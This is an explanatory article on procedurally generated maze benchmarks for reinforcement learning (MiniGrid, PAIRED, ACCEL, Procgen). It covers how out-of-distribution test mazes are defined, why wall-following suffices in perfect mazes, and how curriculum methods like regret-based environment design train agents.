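# Procedurally generated maze benchmarks in reinforcement learning: what they show about generalisation and what they cost to run

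## What is a procedurally generated maze benchmark, and what counts as generalising on it?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error, from rewards. A procedurally generated maze benchmark tests how well the learner does in mazes it has not seen. A generator randomly creates a very large number of small mazes for the learner to train on. Researchers then test it on other mazes, without further training, and record the solved rate, which is the share of attempts in which it reaches the goal before time runs out. They usually call performance under these conditions zero-shot transfer.

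The most widely used benchmark of this kind builds on MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds that Maxime Chevalier-Boisvert, Lucas Willems and Suman Pal released in 2018. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) turned MiniGrid into a test of transfer. *minimax* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) reports that the same benchmark has been used in most later work on unsupervised environment design (UED), a family of methods that choose or build training mazes automatically as the agent learns. These papers usually describe the test mazes as "out-of-distribution" (OOD), meaning that the training generator never or almost never produces them. Those are different conditions, and the suite contains mazes of both kinds.

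### Agents, policies and levels

The learner is the *agent*, and whatever it acts on is its *environment*. At each step the agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment changes in response and produces a numerical reward. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, from the start to success or the time limit. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually discounted so that a reward arriving t steps in is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a constant a little below 1. The agent learns a *policy*, the rule that turns what it has observed into an action. Here the policy is a neural network that gives a probability for each action, so the same agent can take different routes on two attempts at the same maze.

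Nearly all maze experiments train this network with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The agent acts for a while with its current policy, and a second network predicts the return from each situation. The algorithm then raises the probability of actions that did better than predicted and lowers the probability of those that did worse, before discarding the experience and collecting more. "Proximal" refers to a limit on each update. Once the probability of an action has moved by a set fraction, commonly a fifth, moving it further in the same direction does not improve the training objective.

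The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process, ⟨S, A, P, R, γ⟩. S is the set of states the environment can be in and A the set of actions. P gives the probability of each next state, R the reward, and γ the discount. A *partially observable* process adds a set O of observations and a function I from states to observations. Two states may produce the same observation, and the agent then cannot tell from that observation alone which state it is in.

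This still describes a single fixed maze. To describe a whole space of mazes, Dennis and colleagues defined the *underspecified* partially observable process, which adds a set Θ of free parameters. In a maze, these are the positions of the walls, the goal and the agent's start. Each setting θ in Θ gives an ordinary partially observable process, which later papers call a *level*. The value of a policy π on that level is its expected discounted return, V^θ(π) = E[Σ γ^t r_t], where r_t is the reward at step t.

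The definition lets the parameters change at every step, as when a simulation applies varying forces to a robot. Mazes don't need this, because their walls stay fixed for the whole episode. The definition is also a little too narrow for mazes, because θ affects the transitions but not the observations, and the walls of a maze determine what the agent can see. *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (Teoh, Li and Varakantham, 2025) uses a version in which observations depend on θ too.

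The *minimax* software separates a maze's free parameters, which vary from level to level, from static ones such as grid size, which the experimenter fixes before training. A maze can therefore be new because it is an unusual setting of θ or because it lies outside Θ.

### A standard maze, worked through

The standard maze is a grid of 15 by 15 squares. Walls fill the outermost ring, which leaves 13 × 13 = 169 squares for the generator to fill. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) use a generator that starts with an empty room and is allowed 50 wall placements in one version and 25 in another. At each step it picks a square and puts a wall there. Picking a square that already holds a wall changes nothing but still uses up a placement. The generator then picks squares for the goal and the agent's start, and if either lands on a wall, it uses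 a random empty square instead. Dennis and colleagues placed the agent and goal first, then up to 50 walls. In *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022) drew a number between 0 and 60 for each random maze and placed that many walls.

Because some placements are lost, a level can have fewer walls than its budget. Fifty uniformly random placements cover on average 169 × (1 − (168/169)^50), or about 43 squares. Random placement also leaves some levels with no route from start to goal, and even a perfect agent earns nothing on those.

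The agent occupies one square and faces one of four directions. It observes its direction and a small window of squares that includes its own and extends ahead of it. It has no map. The documentation for *AMaze*, the maze environment in *minimax*, lists an option to add the agent's coordinates to the observation, but this is off by default.

Published descriptions give different sizes for the window. Dennis and colleagues give 5 by 5, as does Jiang's *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), a doctoral thesis that collects several of these experiments. The 2021 paper gives 7 by 7. Parker-Holder and colleagues report an observation of 147 numbers, which matches a 7 by 7 window with three numbers per square. A window of 49 squares shows almost twice as much as one of 25, so anyone repeating the experiments has to check the size in the code.

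MiniGrid offers seven actions, but only three are needed in the mazes: turn left, turn right and move forward. The other four (pick up, drop, toggle and done) do nothing useful but remain available, so an untrained agent that chooses uniformly at random wastes four steps in seven on average.

Dennis and colleagues use a convolutional layer with 16 filters to process the 5 by 5 window. The layer's output and an encoding of the agent's direction go into a 256-unit LSTM (a type of recurrent network), and two small layers turn the result into action probabilities. The LSTM carries information from one step to the next. The agent needs this because two junctions on opposite sides of a maze can look identical through the window, and it can tell them apart only by using information from earlier observations.

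The agent receives a single reward when it reaches the goal, equal to 1 − 0.9 × M/T, where M is the step on which it arrives and T is the time limit, normally 250 steps. With that limit, an agent that needs 50 steps earns 0.82, one that needs 200 earns 0.28, one that arrives on the last step earns 0.1, and one that never arrives earns 0. Dennis and colleagues trained with a discount factor of γ = 0.995, so the 0.82 is worth about 0.64 at the start of the episode.

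Descriptions of the maze reward also differ. The 2021 paper and Jiang's thesis both give it as one minus the fraction of the time used, without the factor 0.9. Success in fifty steps then scores 0.80, and the slowest possible success scores the same as failure. For a given policy, the solved rate is the same under either formula because it counts arrivals regardless of speed, but training with the two formulas produces slightly different behaviour.

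### How many mazes there are

The number of ways to choose 50 wall squares out of 169 is 169!/(50! × 119!), or about 2.5 × 10^43. Placing the agent and the goal on two of the remaining 119 squares multiplies this by 14,042. With 25 walls there are about 5 × 10^29 wall layouts, still far more than any experiment could visit.

A typical training run is small by comparison. In *minimax*, the agent takes 256 steps in each of 32 parallel mazes before each of 30,000 network updates. That makes 245,760,000 steps, or 983,040 episodes if every episode lasted the full 250 steps. A good agent finishes sooner and completes more episodes, but even ten million would cover fewer than one in 10^36 of the 50-wall layouts.

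A randomly drawn test maze is almost certain to be new to the agent, but that novelty tells us little about generalisation. The Procgen Benchmark, a set of 16 generated video games that many researchers use to study generalisation, works differently. Under the standard protocol, as Jiang describes it, the agent trains on a fixed list of 200 levels in easy mode or 500 in hard mode, and the test levels come from the full range. An agent can memorise 200 levels but not a stream of mazes that never repeats, unless the training method deliberately brings old mazes back, as some do. A demanding test of generalisation in maze research therefore needs test mazes that differ in kind from the training mazes.

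### The test mazes

Dennis and colleagues tested their agents in six settings, and later papers added more. Two of the six have an unusual number of scattered walls, including *50 Blocks*, which is named for its wall count. The other four have recognisable layouts.

*Four Rooms* divides the grid into four rooms with narrow openings between them. The openings, the agent's start and the room with the goal change randomly with each attempt. The maze is easy because a nearly straight path usually leads to the goal. In *Sixteen Rooms*, the agent has to find its way through up to sixteen small rooms, and there is a second layout of the same type. *Labyrinth* is a spiral that the agent has to follow, and *Labyrinth2* is a rotated copy.

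*Maze* is harder in a different way because its passages branch like a binary tree. Most choices lead to a dead end, and the agent has to back out and try another branch. *Maze2* and *Maze3* are variants. *SmallCorridor* and *LargeCorridor* isolate this backtracking skill. The goal is at the end of one of several corridors, chosen at random, and an agent that enters the wrong one must back out. In *SimpleCrossing*, the agent has to find a way around horizontal and vertical barriers whose positions change between attempts.

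*PerfectMaze* is a family of perfect mazes, which have no loops, so exactly one route joins any two points. A program generates a new maze for every attempt. Jiang's thesis defines three large sizes, M, L and XL, with sides of 21, 51 and 101 squares.

Parker-Holder and colleagues report results on twelve of these mazes, and an average over the twelve mixes two kinds of measurement. For the rooms, labyrinths and mazes with hand-drawn layouts, a solved rate of 80% means the agent succeeded on 80 of 100 attempts at a single maze. For PerfectMaze, it means the agent solved 80 of 100 different mazes, which is better evidence of a general skill.

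### Four kinds of novelty

The weakest test uses **new levels from the same generator**, drawn from the same probability distribution over Θ as the training levels. Success shows that the agent has not just memorised particular mazes, but not that it could handle mazes the generator rarely produces.

In a **shifted-parameter** test, the levels come from the same kind of generator as the training levels, with one setting changed, most often the number of walls. Dennis and colleagues class their two wall-count tests as out-of-distribution and expected all methods to find them easy. However, training can also produce mazes with 50 walls, so the label fits the 50 Blocks test only loosely. If the training generator places up to 50 walls uniformly at random, and walls that land on the same cell count once, a level with the full 50 placements has 50 distinct walls about once in 3,200 levels. The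 rate is about half that if the agent and goal are placed first and also block walls. In either case, a run of a million such levels would contain well over a hundred 50-wall mazes. The typical training maze has 43 walls, so the test does shift the distribution, but the agent has probably trained on mazes just like those in the test.

A test maze can have a layout that the generator could produce but is very unlikely to. Dennis and colleagues call Four Rooms a within-distribution test for this reason: the generator produces mazes with the same number of walls, but random sampling is unlikely to arrange them as four rooms. On the standard grid, a cross that separates four equal rooms covers 25 squares, and four one-square openings reduce that to 21 walls. Each opening can sit in any of six places, which makes 6^4 = 1,296 such layouts. There are about 3.3 × 10^26 ways to place 21 walls, so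 even a generator that always placed exactly 21 would draw a four-room maze about four times in 10^24 levels, far too rarely to expect one in a training run.

The same kind of count shows which other architectures the generators could produce. The figures below are for idealised layouts on the 169 free squares, with walls and doorways one square wide.

| Layout | Walls needed | Budget of 25 | Budget of 50 | 0 to 60 walls |
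|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms, four openings | 21 | possible | possible | possible |
| Sixteen rooms, an opening between every two neighbours | 45 | impossible | possible | possible |
| Perfect maze that fills the grid | 72 | impossible | impossible | impossible |

The perfect maze has 72 walled squares because its corridors, each one square wide, connect 49 junction squares through 48 passages, which leaves 97 squares open. Dennis and colleagues give no wall counts for Labyrinth and Maze, but if those two also fill the grid with single-width corridors, they too need more than 50 walls.

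Whether the training generator cannot produce a test maze or is just unlikely to therefore depends on both the maze and the placement budget. A sixteen-room maze is outside the training range with 25 placements but inside it with 50, yet papers report it under the same heading in both cases. Usage is inconsistent even within one paper. In a separate experiment on small grids with lava, Parker-Holder and colleagues count a test as in-distribution if the training generator can sample its levels directly. By that rule, Four Rooms would be in-distribution for every generator in the table.

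The 2021 paper offers a partial check on whether layouts the generator cannot produce are harder for agents. After 500 million steps on mazes with the 50-wall budget, agents trained on purely random mazes solved most of the test mazes almost every time. The exceptions were Maze and PerfectMaze, and at least PerfectMaze is a type the generator could not have drawn. But the agents also did well on Labyrinth, which is probably outside the generator's range too, so such layouts are not necessarily hard. One reason may be that the agent never sees a whole layout. Its 5 by 5 window shows 24 squares besides its own, which allow at most 2^24, or about 17 million, arrangements of wall and floor, far fewer than the 10^43 for whole layouts. Random mazes can therefore supply many of the local views that a designed maze contains.

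Widening the generator's range to include every maze can make training worse. Dennis and colleagues tried a learned generator that went through the grid square by square and could place any number of walls. Agents trained with it ended up solving mazes with paths of about 2 steps, compared with about 15 for agents trained with the 50-wall design. The researchers attribute this to an untrained generator with that much freedom producing mostly impossible mazes, from which the agents learn nothing.

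**A larger maze than any in training** is the only case that is strictly out-of-distribution whatever the wall budget, because grid size is a static parameter and no setting of θ gives a bigger grid. Parker-Holder and colleagues trained agents on the 15 by 15 grid with ACCEL, their method of building a curriculum by making small edits to earlier mazes, and tested them on larger perfect mazes. The agents solved about 90% of mazes with sides of 21 squares, 53% at 51 squares and at most 8% at 101.

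In a larger maze, the agent has to keep going for longer without a mistake, although the view through its window looks much the same. Parker-Holder and colleagues noticed that successful agents in the 51 by 51 mazes roughly followed the left-hand rule, which means always keeping one side to the wall. In a maze without loops, this rule always leads to the goal eventually. A 51 by 51 perfect maze has 1,249 open squares, so a complete tour along the walls takes about 2,500 forward moves and fewer than 1,700 turns. An agent that followed the rule strictly would therefore have solved every maze within the limit of over 5,000 steps. The 47% failure rate comes from agents that never learned the rule or did not follow it for long enough.

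## Why did mazes seen through a small window become a standard test?

For most of the 2010s, reinforcement learning researchers tested an agent on the game they had trained it on. A common benchmark was the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari games in which an agent keeps meeting nearly identical situations. An agent could score highly there either by learning to play or by learning one long sequence of moves. Around 2018 several groups began testing agents on levels that were not used in training. Level generators made this easy, and mazes were among the first levels they produced.

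### Agents that memorised their levels

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built a platform game called CoinRun to measure generalisation. The agent starts at the far left of a level and has 1,000 steps to reach a coin at the far right, past obstacles that kill it on contact. A numerical seed determines each level, so listing seeds specifies a training set of any size. They trained nine agents for 256 million steps each. Eight had training sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and the ninth got a new level in every episode. They measured each agent over 10,000 episodes and repeated the experiment five times with fresh training sets.

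An agent with a small network, trained on 100 levels, solved 99% of those levels and 67% of unseen ones. Even when trained on 16,000 levels, it did slightly better on those than on unseen ones. A larger network needed fewer levels to generalise, and standard remedies for overfitting, such as distorting the images, also helped.

The same paper includes a maze experiment, RandomMazes, that resembles the later benchmark. The agent sees a patch of 9 by 9 squares around itself and has 500 steps to find the goal in a square maze with sides of 3 to 25 squares. Like later maze agents, it uses a network with an LSTM. The table gives the percentage of levels that agents with the larger network solved in each game.

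| Training levels | CoinRun, training | CoinRun, unseen | RandomMazes, training | RandomMazes, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | – | – |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 87.5 |
| 64,000 | – | – | 98.6 | 97.7 |
| 128,000 | – | – | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| No limit | 98.1 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 99.4 |

In CoinRun the gap had almost closed at 16,000 levels, but in the mazes it was still 12 points and closed only somewhere between 64,000 and 128,000 levels. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that the need to remember past observations made generalising harder. That is plausible, but the CoinRun agents had no LSTM, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference came from the mazes and how much from the difficulty of training a network with memory.

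The Procgen Benchmark extended the work to 16 games. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, for 200 million steps each. In some games, agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many games, agents with more training levels also scored higher on those levels. The researchers attribute this to the easy levels in a large set, which prepare the agent for hard ones.

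The researchers also imitated the old way of testing, in which each episode began at the first level of a fixed sequence, moved on when the agent succeeded and ended when it failed. Agents became competent at the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. The researchers then tested them on levels drawn at random and found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

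One of the 16 games is a maze in which a mouse looks for a piece of cheese. The agent normally sees the whole maze. Finding the cheese gives the only reward, and a perfect average score is 10. As a baseline, Cobbe and colleagues trained an agent with its observations blanked out, and it averaged 4 on the hard setting. An agent that sees nothing therefore finds the cheese in about 40% of the mazes, presumably because many of them are small. With 500 training levels, the plotted scores for ordinary agents stay below 8 even on the levels they trained on, which is less than two thirds of the way from the baseline to a perfect score. The benchmark includes a variant with larger mazes and a restricted view, which Cobbe and colleagues describe as far more difficult because the agent has to use memory.

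The CoinRun paper recommended training on a fixed set of levels as the best way to measure generalisation, because a method can speed up learning on an endless stream of levels without making the agent generalise better. The MiniGrid maze benchmark instead trained agents on an endless stream of mazes and tested them on mazes of a different kind.

### From Doom to a grid

Three-dimensional mazes came first. DeepMind Lab, released in 2016, offered first-person mazes in which the agent's starting position and the goal move between episodes. In 2019, Harries, Lee and colleagues introduced *MazeExplorer*, which generates mazes for the first-person shooter Doom, with separate maps for training and testing. They argued that Doom ran faster than DeepMind Lab and was easier to customise, and that controlling an agent in three dimensions was closer to robotics than playing games like CoinRun.

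In their experiments, an agent had to collect nine keys. Agents trained on one fixed 10-by-10 map learned to collect nearly all of them. On unseen maps, they averaged 5.3 keys at the same size, against 2.3 for an untrained agent, and 1.9 at 20 by 20. Training on ten maps, with random starting points and key positions, raised these averages to 8.3 on the smaller maps and 4.3 on the larger ones. But randomising the start and the keys on the single original map gave 8.2 and 4.1, so most of the improvement required no new mazes. Six test maps and three runs per setting are too few to conclude much about the small remaining difference.

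MiniGrid became popular for more practical reasons. *BabyAI* (2018), a platform for agents that follow written instructions, used it early on and noted that its tasks had adjustable difficulty. *Reinforcement Learning with Competitive Ensembles of Information-Constrained Primitives* (2019) adds that researchers can easily change the grid size and the number of rooms and objects, which is useful for building curricula and testing generalisation.

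Dennis and colleagues had a further requirement when they developed PAIRED in 2020. Their method trains a second neural network, the generator, to build the levels, so they needed an environment that it could assemble piece by piece. This is simple on a grid, where the generator chooses a square for the next object at each step. A CoinRun or Procgen level comes from a seed, and consecutive seeds give unrelated levels, so a generator that could choose only seeds would have no way to make a level slightly harder.

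Later researchers kept the task and most of the test mazes. Jiang added perfect mazes and corridors to the set. In 2022 Parker-Holder and colleagues tested their ACCEL method on the same task. Their paper, *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, reprints scores from a 2021 paper for two older methods, including PAIRED, instead of reporting new runs. The 2023 *minimax* software reproduces the earlier mazes exactly so that researchers can compare new results with old ones, which by then was a reason to use the suite regardless of its merits as a test.

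### What mazes offer, and what a richer world costs

Jiang and colleagues give several reasons for using mazes. A maze's difficulty is easy to judge from the number of obstacles and the distance to the goal. Anyone can watch an agent and understand what it is doing. The number of possible layouts is enormous, and the simulation takes little compute. Mazes also combine two hard problems, acting on partial information and coping with unseen tasks. The researchers call the environment a "petri dish", a place to try ideas quickly before testing them elsewhere.

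The length of the shortest path is a reasonable guide to the difficulty of whole sets of training mazes, but a weak one to how hard a single maze is for an agent with a small window. Dennis and colleagues tracked this length along with the number of walls and the distance to the goal, and used the shortest paths of the mazes an agent had solved to measure how complex its behaviour was. All of these describe the maze as seen from above. An agent with a small window has to search, and may enter dead ends that the shortest path leaves out. In a 15 by 15 perfect maze with the goal 20 squares from the start, a lucky agent gets there in 20 moves, while one that explores every other branch first can need more than 150. The number of walls can't help predict the difficulty of such a maze, since every perfect maze of that size has 72 inner walls.

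*Avalon* (Albrecht, Fetterman and colleagues, 2022) gives up simplicity for realism. It is a three-dimensional survival game with generated landscapes, plants, predators and buildings. The agent gets colour images with depth information and controls a head, a body and two hands through 21 action dimensions. In all 20 tasks the agent must find food and stay alive, and only the generated worlds differ. In one task the food lies across a chasm, and in another it is at the top of a cliff.

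Thirty-two people played 1,000 test worlds in virtual reality, for about 215 hours in total, to set a scale on which a random agent scores 0 and the average person 1. After 50 million steps of training on the 16 basic tasks, the best of three learning algorithms averaged 0.20 over all 20 tasks. Ten times as much training raised that to 0.23. The agents did best at eating food placed near them, scoring around 0.7. On "navigate", which puts a series of obstacles between the agent and its food, two of the algorithms scored 0.000 and the third 0.012, rising to 0.040 with the longer training. When Albrecht and colleagues removed the curriculum that starts with easy worlds, the agents did no better than random.

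A benchmark can't show which method is better if every method scores close to zero. The maze suite has both easy and hard mazes, and training methods get visibly different scores on it. Imbue's *Avalon* (2022), the project's web page, reports that well-tuned PPO did reasonably on the basic tasks but that most reinforcement learning algorithms struggled with tasks that combine several skills. Because of these results, the company, formerly called Generally Intelligent, turned to agents that reason more explicitly, and it now concentrates on text-based settings such as code editors and browsers. It still considers Avalon useful for basic research but is unlikely to add much to it.

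This is a good argument for starting with something simpler than Avalon, but it doesn't show that success in a simple maze will carry over to a complex world. A very simple strategy may also be enough to pass a simple test. How simple that strategy can be depends largely on what the agent sees.

### What the small window changes

An agent with a restricted view can't plan a route it can't see, so it has to look for the goal, back out of dead ends and remember something about where it has been. Dennis and colleagues still expected the restricted view to make some of their tests easier, because earlier work had linked partial observability to better generalisation in grid worlds. They also used the window to explain PAIRED's results on the hard mazes. The agent's view of the generated levels looked much like the inside of a maze, although the generator had been given no description of a maze.

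The earlier work, *Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Ye, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020), studied two-dimensional arcade games. It shifted the agent's view so that the agent stayed in the same place in the picture, rotated it to match the direction the agent was facing, and cropped it to the agent's surroundings. Agents with the resulting view did better on unseen levels. But only cropping hides anything, and the other two operations change the frame of reference, so a result for all three together is weak evidence about partial observability.

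*Extrapolation in Gridworld Markov-Decision Processes* (2020) has a simple example of a change of frame. It redraws a room of 7 by 7 squares on an 11 by 11 grid, with the agent always at the centre and the whole room still visible. A wall directly above the agent now always appears at the same place in the input. On an ordinary map, such a wall would appear in a different place for every position of the agent, and the network would have to learn the same response many times.

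One experiment separates the effect of centring the view on the agent from the effect of hiding part of the room. The agents in *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalization in a situated agent* (2019) learned to put objects in places such as a bed, in a small grid room. Agents whose view scrolled with them took longer to train than agents with a fixed view, but they generalised better. The scrolling view sometimes hid the bed, so the agents might have generalised better because they had to use memory. To test this, the researchers made the scrolling view twice as large as the room, so that everything stayed in sight, and compared it with a fixed view of the same size. They concluded that the agent-centred frame, not the hiding, explained the better generalisation.

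This matters for the maze suite because MiniGrid's window shifts, rotates and crops the grid all at once. Giving the agent the full grid doesn't isolate the effect of hiding part of it either. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026) points out that MiniGrid's standard full view is aligned with the world rather than the agent, so switching to it changes the frame of reference as well as how much the agent sees. A fair comparison would need a full view that still moves and turns with the agent.

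Cropping probably matters more in a maze than it did in that small room, because random training mazes contain many of the local views found in a new maze. An agent that has learned what to do at a corner or a dead end can use that knowledge in a new layout.

Hiding information is not enough to produce this benefit. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023) trained a recurrent agent on 128 mazes, showing it only its own location and hiding the corridors and goal. The agent memorised its routes through those mazes but never did better on new ones than it had before training. Location helps an agent recall a maze it knows but gives it no information about the walls of a new one. The type of observation may not be the only cause, though, because the training set was also very small. Even after training on 1,000 mazes, the RandomMazes agents failed on almost a third of new ones.

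### Following the wall

The left-hand rule solves any maze without loops, and it needs only local views. The agent follows the wall on its left. At each square it turns left if it can, goes straight on if it can't, turns right if neither is possible, and turns round at a dead end.

We can prove that this works by considering a branch, meaning everything beyond one passage. We claim that an agent that enters a branch and follows the rule will visit every square in it and leave through the same passage. This is true if the branch is a single dead-end square, because the agent turns round and leaves. In a larger branch, the agent reaches the first square and takes the leftmost exit, which leads into a smaller branch. Because the maze has no loops, the only way out of that smaller branch is the way in. If the claim is true for smaller branches, the agent visits all of this one and returns to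 the first square. Still following the wall, it takes the next exit, and so on until the only exit left is the passage it first came in by. The claim therefore holds for branches of every size. From the starting square, the agent goes through each branch in turn, so it visits the whole maze, including the goal.

An agent following the rule walks along each passage at most once in each direction. In a 15 by 15 perfect maze with 97 open squares, a complete tour takes 192 forward moves. MiniGrid counts turning as a separate action, which adds at most 128 turns, so a tour can exceed the usual limit of 250 steps. But the agent reaches a randomly placed goal after about half a tour on average, so the rule fails only when the goal is very late in the tour.

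The proof fails for mazes with loops. An agent that follows a block of wall touching no other wall will circle that block for ever. Random training levels contain many such blocks, so training on them doesn't reward strict wall-following. A trained agent needs at least some way to leave these blocks.

The rule also needs little memory. *Neuromorphic Navigation in Static and Dynamic Environments with Dual-Timescale Neuron-Astrocyte Memory* (2026) compares what several classical maze rules store. A wall follower keeps its heading and a flag for whether it is following a wall. The Pledge algorithm adds a preferred direction and a count of turns. Trémaux's method, which can handle loops, marks the passages the agent has used, so its memory grows with the maze.

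In MiniGrid, a wall follower needs even less memory, because the window turns with the agent and the agent doesn't have to remember its heading. It needs exactly one bit, which records whether its last action was a left turn. If the agent walks north into a junction and finds an opening on its left, it turns left and faces west. The open passage it came from is now on its left, so an agent with no memory would turn left again and walk back the way it came. An agent that remembers the left turn goes forward instead. Together with this bit, the agent only has to check whether the squares to its left and ahead are open, which gives eight cases in all, and random mazes contain each of them many times.

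The layout of a perfect maze may therefore be far outside the training distribution while every decision in it is familiar to the agent. The solved rate on such mazes is evidence that the agent searches reliably, but not that it builds a map. Even a perfect memory of the squares already visited would save little time, because an agent that doesn't know the goal's location still has to go into dead ends and come out again.

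The RandomMazes levels were generated with Kruskal's algorithm, which produces mazes without loops, so following a wall would have solved nearly all of them within the 500 steps. Agents trained on 1,000 levels still failed on 32% of new ones. Until the number of training mazes became very large, memorising them was evidently easier for the agents than learning this simple strategy.

Some trained agents do seem to follow walls. *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments* (2016) found that a network without memory did about as well as one with an LSTM in mazes with a fixed layout, and suggested wall-following as one possible reason. The network may also have stored the maze in its weights. In *Semi-parametric Topological Memory for Navigation* (2018), the difference between networks with and without an LSTM was again small and inconsistent, but those agents had to use 10,000 steps of recorded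 footage, more than an ordinary LSTM can retain.

*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023) reports the clearest case. Its blind agents spent most of each episode close to a wall, even though their training rewarded them for reaching the target quickly. A simple classifier could detect from the state of an agent's memory whether its last action had caused a collision. An agent trained in a single environment with fixed coordinates memorised the shortest routes and did not follow walls. Varied training environments, together with poor sensing, seem to have produced the wall-following.

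For the maze suite itself, the evidence is the remark in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* about the left-hand rule and the agents that succeeded in the 51 by 51 mazes. The remark doesn't include how often those agents kept to the wall or what they did when they left it. It fits the argument above, but an agent that searches each branch in turn for some other reason could look much the same.

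A more powerful memory should not help much if one bit of memory can be enough, and so far it has not helped. Jiang and colleagues replaced the LSTM with S5, a type of network designed for long sequences. With S5, the average solved rate across the test suite was lower for four of the six training methods and about the same for the other two. The researchers suggest that episodes of 250 steps are too short for a longer memory to help. They also found S5 more sensitive to its training settings, which could explain part of the result.

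Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, offer a general test of whether memory matters in a task. They call a task memory-improvable if an agent given more information about the true state does better than one given less, with everything else about equal. Without such a gap, a recurrent agent's high score may not come from memory. In several robot-control tasks, for example, recurrent agents with some inputs hidden did better than memoryless agents that saw everything.

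Their benchmark includes two DeepMind Lab mazes rebuilt in MiniGrid, with a window of only 3 by 2 squares. Over 30 runs, agents with memory did better than agents without it and worse than agents with fuller information, so both mazes pass the test. The researchers left out a third maze because it was too difficult for all three of their algorithms. Unlike the mazes in the MiniGrid suite, which have new layouts, these mazes keep the same layout and change the start and the goal, so an agent can learn the map during training and use its memory to work out where it is.

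The test also doesn't measure how much memory a task needs. A perfect maze could pass even if an agent needs only one bit of memory, to keep from turning back at a junction while following a wall. Mazes with loops, such as Sixteen Rooms, are better for testing whether an agent remembers anything like a map, because an agent that forgets where it has been can circle until its time runs out.

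## How are agents trained for mazes they have never seen?

Most of the methods compared on the maze suite train a similar agent with the same learning algorithm, PPO, but differ in which mazes the agent practises on. The simplest method draws mazes at random. The others use the agent's results so far to decide what it practises on next, and they use different criteria for which mazes are worth practising on.

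### Random mazes and worst-case mazes

Domain randomisation (DR) generates a new random maze for each episode, regardless of the agent's performance. The agent learns to maximise its average return over all the mazes the generator produces, and failing a rare kind of maze barely lowers that average. The mix of mazes also stays the same throughout training, so a good agent spends much of its time on mazes it can already solve.

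A worst-case adversary, also called a minimax adversary, is a second network that builds the mazes and receives the negative of the agent's return as its reward. Its reward is highest when the agent fails, and the surest way to achieve that is to build an impossible maze. On the standard grid, two walls are enough, because they can block both squares next to a goal in a corner. The agent then gets no reward whatever it does, so it has nothing to learn from.

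Dennis and colleagues saw a similar collapse with a simulated hopping robot. Their adversary could twist the robot's joints. Over 300 training rounds, its strength grew from 10% to 100% of the robot's. At full strength, it kept the robot's reward at zero for the rest of training.

The same paper relates these methods to rules from decision theory for choosing when probabilities are unknown. DR corresponds to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which treats every possibility as equally likely. The worst-case adversary corresponds to Wald's maximin rule, which selects the option with the best worst outcome. Either rule can reject a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible. Suppose one policy scores 0 on both of two levels, while another scores 100 on the first and −1 on the second. Maximin selects the first policy because its worst score is higher. Now suppose there are five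 levels and a score of 75 counts as success. One policy scores 75 on all five, and each of its rivals scores 100 on four and 0 on the fifth. Averaging ranks the rivals higher, at 80 to 75, although each fails on one level.

Savage's rule, minimax regret, gets both cases right. The regret of a policy π on a level θ is the return of the best policy for that level minus the return of π:

Regret^θ(π) = V^θ(π\*) − V^θ(π)

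The rule picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. In the first case the largest regrets are 100 and 1, so the rule picks the second policy. In the second case it picks the steady policy, which has a regret of 25 on every level, while each of the other policies has a regret of 100 on the level it fails. Using regret also removes the incentive to build impossible mazes, because even the best policy gets no reward in them and so their regret is zero.

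### PAIRED: a second agent as the yardstick

Calculating regret exactly requires knowing the best possible return on each level. PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design) instead uses the return of a second agent, the antagonist. Three networks learn together: the antagonist, a generator that builds mazes, and the protagonist, which is the agent that researchers later test. Each round of training has four steps.

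1. The generator builds a maze on an empty grid, one object at a time. At each step it sees the whole grid, the step number and a list of 50 random numbers, which allow it to build different mazes on different occasions. It places the agent first, then the goal, and then tries to place a wall on each of 50 further steps.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play the maze several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
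4. PPO updates all three networks. The generator and the antagonist get a reward for high regret, and the protagonist for low regret.

Papers differ in the order in which the generator places the walls, start and goal. In the 2021 experiments by Jiang and colleagues, the generator placed the walls first, so it could choose the start and goal to suit the finished layout.

The fourth step also varies. Dennis and colleagues found that students that optimised their own ordinary reward learned to solve more complex mazes than students that optimised regret. They suspected that regret was too noisy, because it depends on the other agent's luck, which a student cannot see or control. The agents in their transfer tests nevertheless optimised regret. For these agents, the program subtracted the other agent's best return in small amounts at every step, because a single deduction at the end would have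 punished the agent for reaching the goal. In the 2021 experiments, both students maximised their own returns.

PAIRED is meant to produce a curriculum that gets harder as the protagonist improves. The maze reward is higher for faster solutions, so the generator's reward is highest for an easy maze that the antagonist solves and the protagonist doesn't. If the protagonist fails, the regret is about 0.96 when the antagonist needs 10 steps, but only 0.28 when it needs 200. Once the protagonist learns the easy maze, the generator has to find a harder one to get any reward.

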